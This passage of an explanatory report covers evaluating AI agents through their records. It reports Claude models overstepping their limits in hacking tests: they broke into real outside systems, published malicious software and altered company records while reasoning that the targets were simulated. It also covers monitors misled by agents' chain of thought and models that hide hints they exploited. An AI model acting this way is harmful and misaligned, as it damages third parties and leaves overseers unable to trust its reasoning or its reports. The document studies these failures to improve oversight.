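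For Claude Sonnet 4, the script and the judge flagged runs at the same rate but often flagged different ones. The number of runs flagged only by the script must have equaled the number flagged only by the judge, so a developer who compared only the totals would have missed the disagreement.

Two experts labelled 100 of GPT-4o's runs to check how reliable the judge, GPT-4.1, was. The experts agreed with each other 94% of the time, but the judge disagreed with them on 39% of the runs. The experts found unsafe behaviour in 72% of the runs and the judge in only 36%. The judge often took an error message to mean that the agent had failed, although the agent had recovered and gone on to the dangerous part. It also tended to miss harm when an agent carried out a bad request without saying it agreed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their rates of unsafe behaviour as minimum estimates.

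### Faulty work behind successful results

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, counted faults in successful runs. They collected 31,264 runs by agents built on six models, using tasks with known correct results. The agents succeeded in 31,135 of these runs (99.6%), so pass rates could hardly distinguish the agents. The study's annotation procedure labelled 2,904 of the successful runs (9.3%) as faulty. Some agents had ignored an error message, committed themselves on weak evidence or saved changes before resolving an ambiguity in the request.

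The 9.3% rate is uncertain. Two people independently labelled a sample of 300 runs, and the procedure agreed with the final human verdict on 280 of them. If it was wrong equally often on the successful runs, it mislabelled about 2,100 of them, which is a lot compared with 2,904 faults. The true rate could be well above 9.3% if the mistakes were mostly missed faults, or well below it if they were mostly false alarms.

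A fault in a successful run may have done no harm. For example, an agent may save its work before checking it, and the work may turn out to be correct. Calling that step a fault is partly a prediction that doing the same on other tasks will sometimes leave errors in the saved work.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, scored the quality of each step instead of labelling whole runs. They tested 21 models on 320 tasks, in more than 16,000 trials. A model judge gave every turn four scores from 0 to 1, for pursuing the right goal (g), working efficiently (e), using the available information (i) and checking results (v). It combined them as

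turn score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v).

If an agent works efficiently, uses all the information and half-checks its result, the bracket comes to 0.9. But if it is mostly pursuing the wrong goal, with a g of 0.3, the turn scores only 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The process score is the average of the turn scores, and a trial passes only if its process score is at least 0.60 and its result score is at least 0.75.

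In one trial, an agent got a perfect score for its result but only 0.38 for its process, because it spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before stumbling on the answer. Wu and colleagues report that requiring a good process as well as a good result "filters 21.2% of lucky passes", which probably means it rejects about a fifth of the trials that would pass on results alone.

Their training experiment suggests that the process score measures something useful. They trained three models on 5,000 successful trajectories, chosen either at random or for high process scores. Training on the high-scoring trajectories produced better results, with the largest model averaging 0.64, compared with 0.55 after random selection. Every trajectory had succeeded, so the success label could not explain the gain, although the high-scoring ones may have differed in other ways, such as length.

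An average over turns would hide a single disastrous action, because one terrible turn in a run of 40 can lower the process score by at most 0.025. ClawTrack therefore handles dangerous actions separately and sets the score for the result to zero if the agent does something like delete data without permission.

### Why Claude models attacked real systems

The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own hacking tests show how much a record can add to a score. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations the company had reached by July had noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had only counted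 the secrets found, these runs would probably have looked like ordinary failures.

The records also contained the models' reasons:

| Model | What it did | How its chain of thought explained the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed | The internet was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered a real company's user records | The company was real but part of the exercise |
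| Internal research model | Broke into an outsider's system after its own target shut down | The internet was a replica, until the model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine after failing eight times to abandon the task | The machine was part of the exercise |

All four models gained unauthorised access, but they may need different remedies. To investigate, Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with small changes to the record. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% when the researchers added evidence that the company was real. The rate fell to 23% when a banner on the company's system prohibited access, and to zero when the operator prohibited it directly. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so only information about permission changed its behaviour. When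 the instructions let the internal research model abandon the task without penalty, it always did so soon after its target disappeared.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' explanations. It wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed.

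The replays of Mythos 5 were one reason for the change. If the model attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. The researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software. In 88% of replays, the model then acknowledged that its target might be real, compared with 11% without the evidence. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence.

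The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The researchers found no evidence that it was knowingly lying.

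The model's stated belief still mattered somewhat. When told outright that a machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated way to do so. Momentum also seems to have mattered. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when there were three turns in between.

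In July, Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop attacking the real company as a hopeful sign. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A single record shows only what a model did once, so the good decision may have been luck, like a blunder that happens to win a chess game.

These experiments have weaknesses. Some replays began with harmful actions already in the record, which may have encouraged more. The researchers also used language models to classify many of the responses and could not check them all by hand.

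### How often models mention what influenced them

The software that runs an agent logs its tool calls, so the log is a reliable account of what the agent did, as long as the agent cannot alter it. The model writes the chain of thought itself and may leave out things that affected the next action.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of chains of thought by Chen and colleagues. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning was no sign that the model had disclosed the hint.

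Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward. These models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, even though this is the kind of behavior a reader would most want to know about.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with the same six types of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method mattered more than model size in how often a model acknowledged hints.

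The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints depends on what counts as acknowledgment. When Young compared three automated methods on the same cases, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by the choice of method.

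Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found contradictions in models' ordinary answers. For example, a model might give the same answer to two contradictory questions and a different argument for each. Models that reason at length before answering did better but were still not entirely faithful.

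Suppose a hidden influence changes 20 of a model's 100 answers. If the model mentions the influence in a quarter of those cases, the reader learns of five, and 15 of the other 95 records leave out an influence that was present. If the model mentions it in 90% of those cases, only two of the other 82 records leave it out. A mention is good evidence that the influence was present, but a reader can infer little from a record without one unless the model usually mentions such influences.

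Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued in a 2025 article for METR, cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), that incomplete reasoning can still be useful. A reader looking for dangerous behaviour needs only an account that tends to reveal the danger, even if it describes the model's decision imperfectly. The hint experiments may also be a harsh test, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, while planning a break-in lasting many hours would probably be hard without notes.

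The final answer alone reveals much less than the chain of thought. Young counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, so developers also need to be careful about how they use it.

### Errors and costs of model judges

An agent's chain of thought can mislead a judge that reads it. Anthropic tested a monitor, a model that reviews records after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to conclude that the internet was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%.

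Removing the reasoning every time could make the monitor miss other harmful actions. The same monitor caught the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. It flagged none of the messages, tool calls or tool results. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and follow up an alarm from either run, but this would cost more and produce more false alarms.

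False alarms are already a problem. In the test by Liu and colleagues, models not specially trained for the task flagged 42% to 50% of runs, although only 14.8% were labelled faulty. Even if they caught every fault, about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on labelled runs flagged 18.2% and caught 81% of the faults, so about a third of its alarms were false. If a company reviewed 10,000 such runs a day, the smaller model would flag about 1,800 for a second look, compared with at least 4,200 for the others.

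A judge may also favour work that resembles its own, as the engine Crafty did when it graded world champions. In ClawTrack, Claude Opus 4.8 helped to write the scoring criteria and then graded the runs. On tasks without images or video, it gave its own runs the highest average process score, 0.670, just above the 0.660 it gave Claude Opus 4.7. This doesn't prove bias, since Opus 4.8 ranked GPT-5.5 above itself on the other tasks and its scores closely matched those of human graders. Scores from four judges had an average correlation of 0.81, but judges can agree that strongly and still each score their own model slightly too high.

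Developers can measure a judge's errors by testing it on cases that people have already examined. AISI estimated how much cheating a monitor missed by testing it on examples that staff had found by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as minimum estimates. In one case, staff had accidentally made a hacking exercise impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This action set off a security alert, which would have worked whatever the model's chain of thought contained.

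Reading every step also costs money. ClawTrack's judge read about 21% as many tokens as the agents had, which is affordable for most tests but adds up over millions of runs. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by starting with simple automatic checks. It uses a language model when those checks leave doubt or reveal a weakness, and keeps the most expensive reviews for the weakest or least certain parts of a run.

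### Valid but unusual routes

A judge that compares a run with one approved solution will mark down an agent that reaches the goal in another way. Shi and colleagues try to avoid this by having a model draft several plans and keeping only the steps that appear in most of them. Suppose three of five plans for booking a trip include checking the traveller's calendar and one includes converting the prices into another currency. Only the calendar check becomes a milestone, and the agent can take any route between milestones.

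This gives agents more freedom but still favours conventional routes. An agent might sensibly skip the calendar because the user has already given the dates, and most ordinary plans would probably not have included AlphaGo's 37th move. If the same model drafts all the plans, they may also share a blind spot.

The penalty becomes more serious if the judge can end a run. DynSTEER stops agents that do something dangerous, keep getting low scores or make no progress towards the next milestone. This saved 17.7% of the steps on one benchmark and 8.4% on another. But an agent that looks stuck may be trying an unfamiliar method that would have worked, and stopping it makes the run fail. Fishtest avoids this problem because an engine that plays strange moves still gets the point if it wins.

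### Checking actions without trusting the reasoning

A developer who distrusts both the chain of thought and the judge can check the logged actions with an ordinary program. Flynt's GroundEval, which detected an agent's failure to retrieve a necessary document, works this way. Before the test, a person approves a list of what the agent must look up and what it is allowed to use. The program then checks the agent's searches and the documents it opened against that list.

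One type of question is about what somebody could have known at a certain time, such as whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. An agent's answer is invalid if it relies on a report from 12 March, even if the customer was likely to leave, because the employee could not have seen that report on 5 March. GroundEval multiplies the agent's score by (1 − v)², where v is the share of its tool calls that broke a rule. An otherwise perfect agent that broke a rule in a quarter of its calls would score 0.56.

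In one test, an agent concluded that a personnel employee could have known about a design discussion because she had attended a meeting with the people involved. The agent had opened meeting transcripts that her role did not allow her to see. The program counted seven violations, and would have done so whatever explanation the agent gave.

Flynt's evidence for the method is limited. The main experiment tested one model on 96 questions about an invented company. The two model judges that rated a bad answer highly were given only the answer, so the comparison doesn't show that a judge with access to the log would have missed the fault. The final answers in all three of Flynt's detailed examples were wrong, so comparing them with an answer key would have exposed the errors. A right answer based on forbidden evidence would have been a better demonstration of the method.

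Such a program can enforce only rules that somebody has written down. It could easily have protected the backups in the server example, but the log of a break-in may not show who owns the machine. The internal research model attacked systems it believed were other contestants' targets, and its actions looked much like those of an ordinary exercise. A list of permitted machines would have let a program flag the first connection to any other machine, whatever the model believed about it. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which machines the model was allowed to attack.
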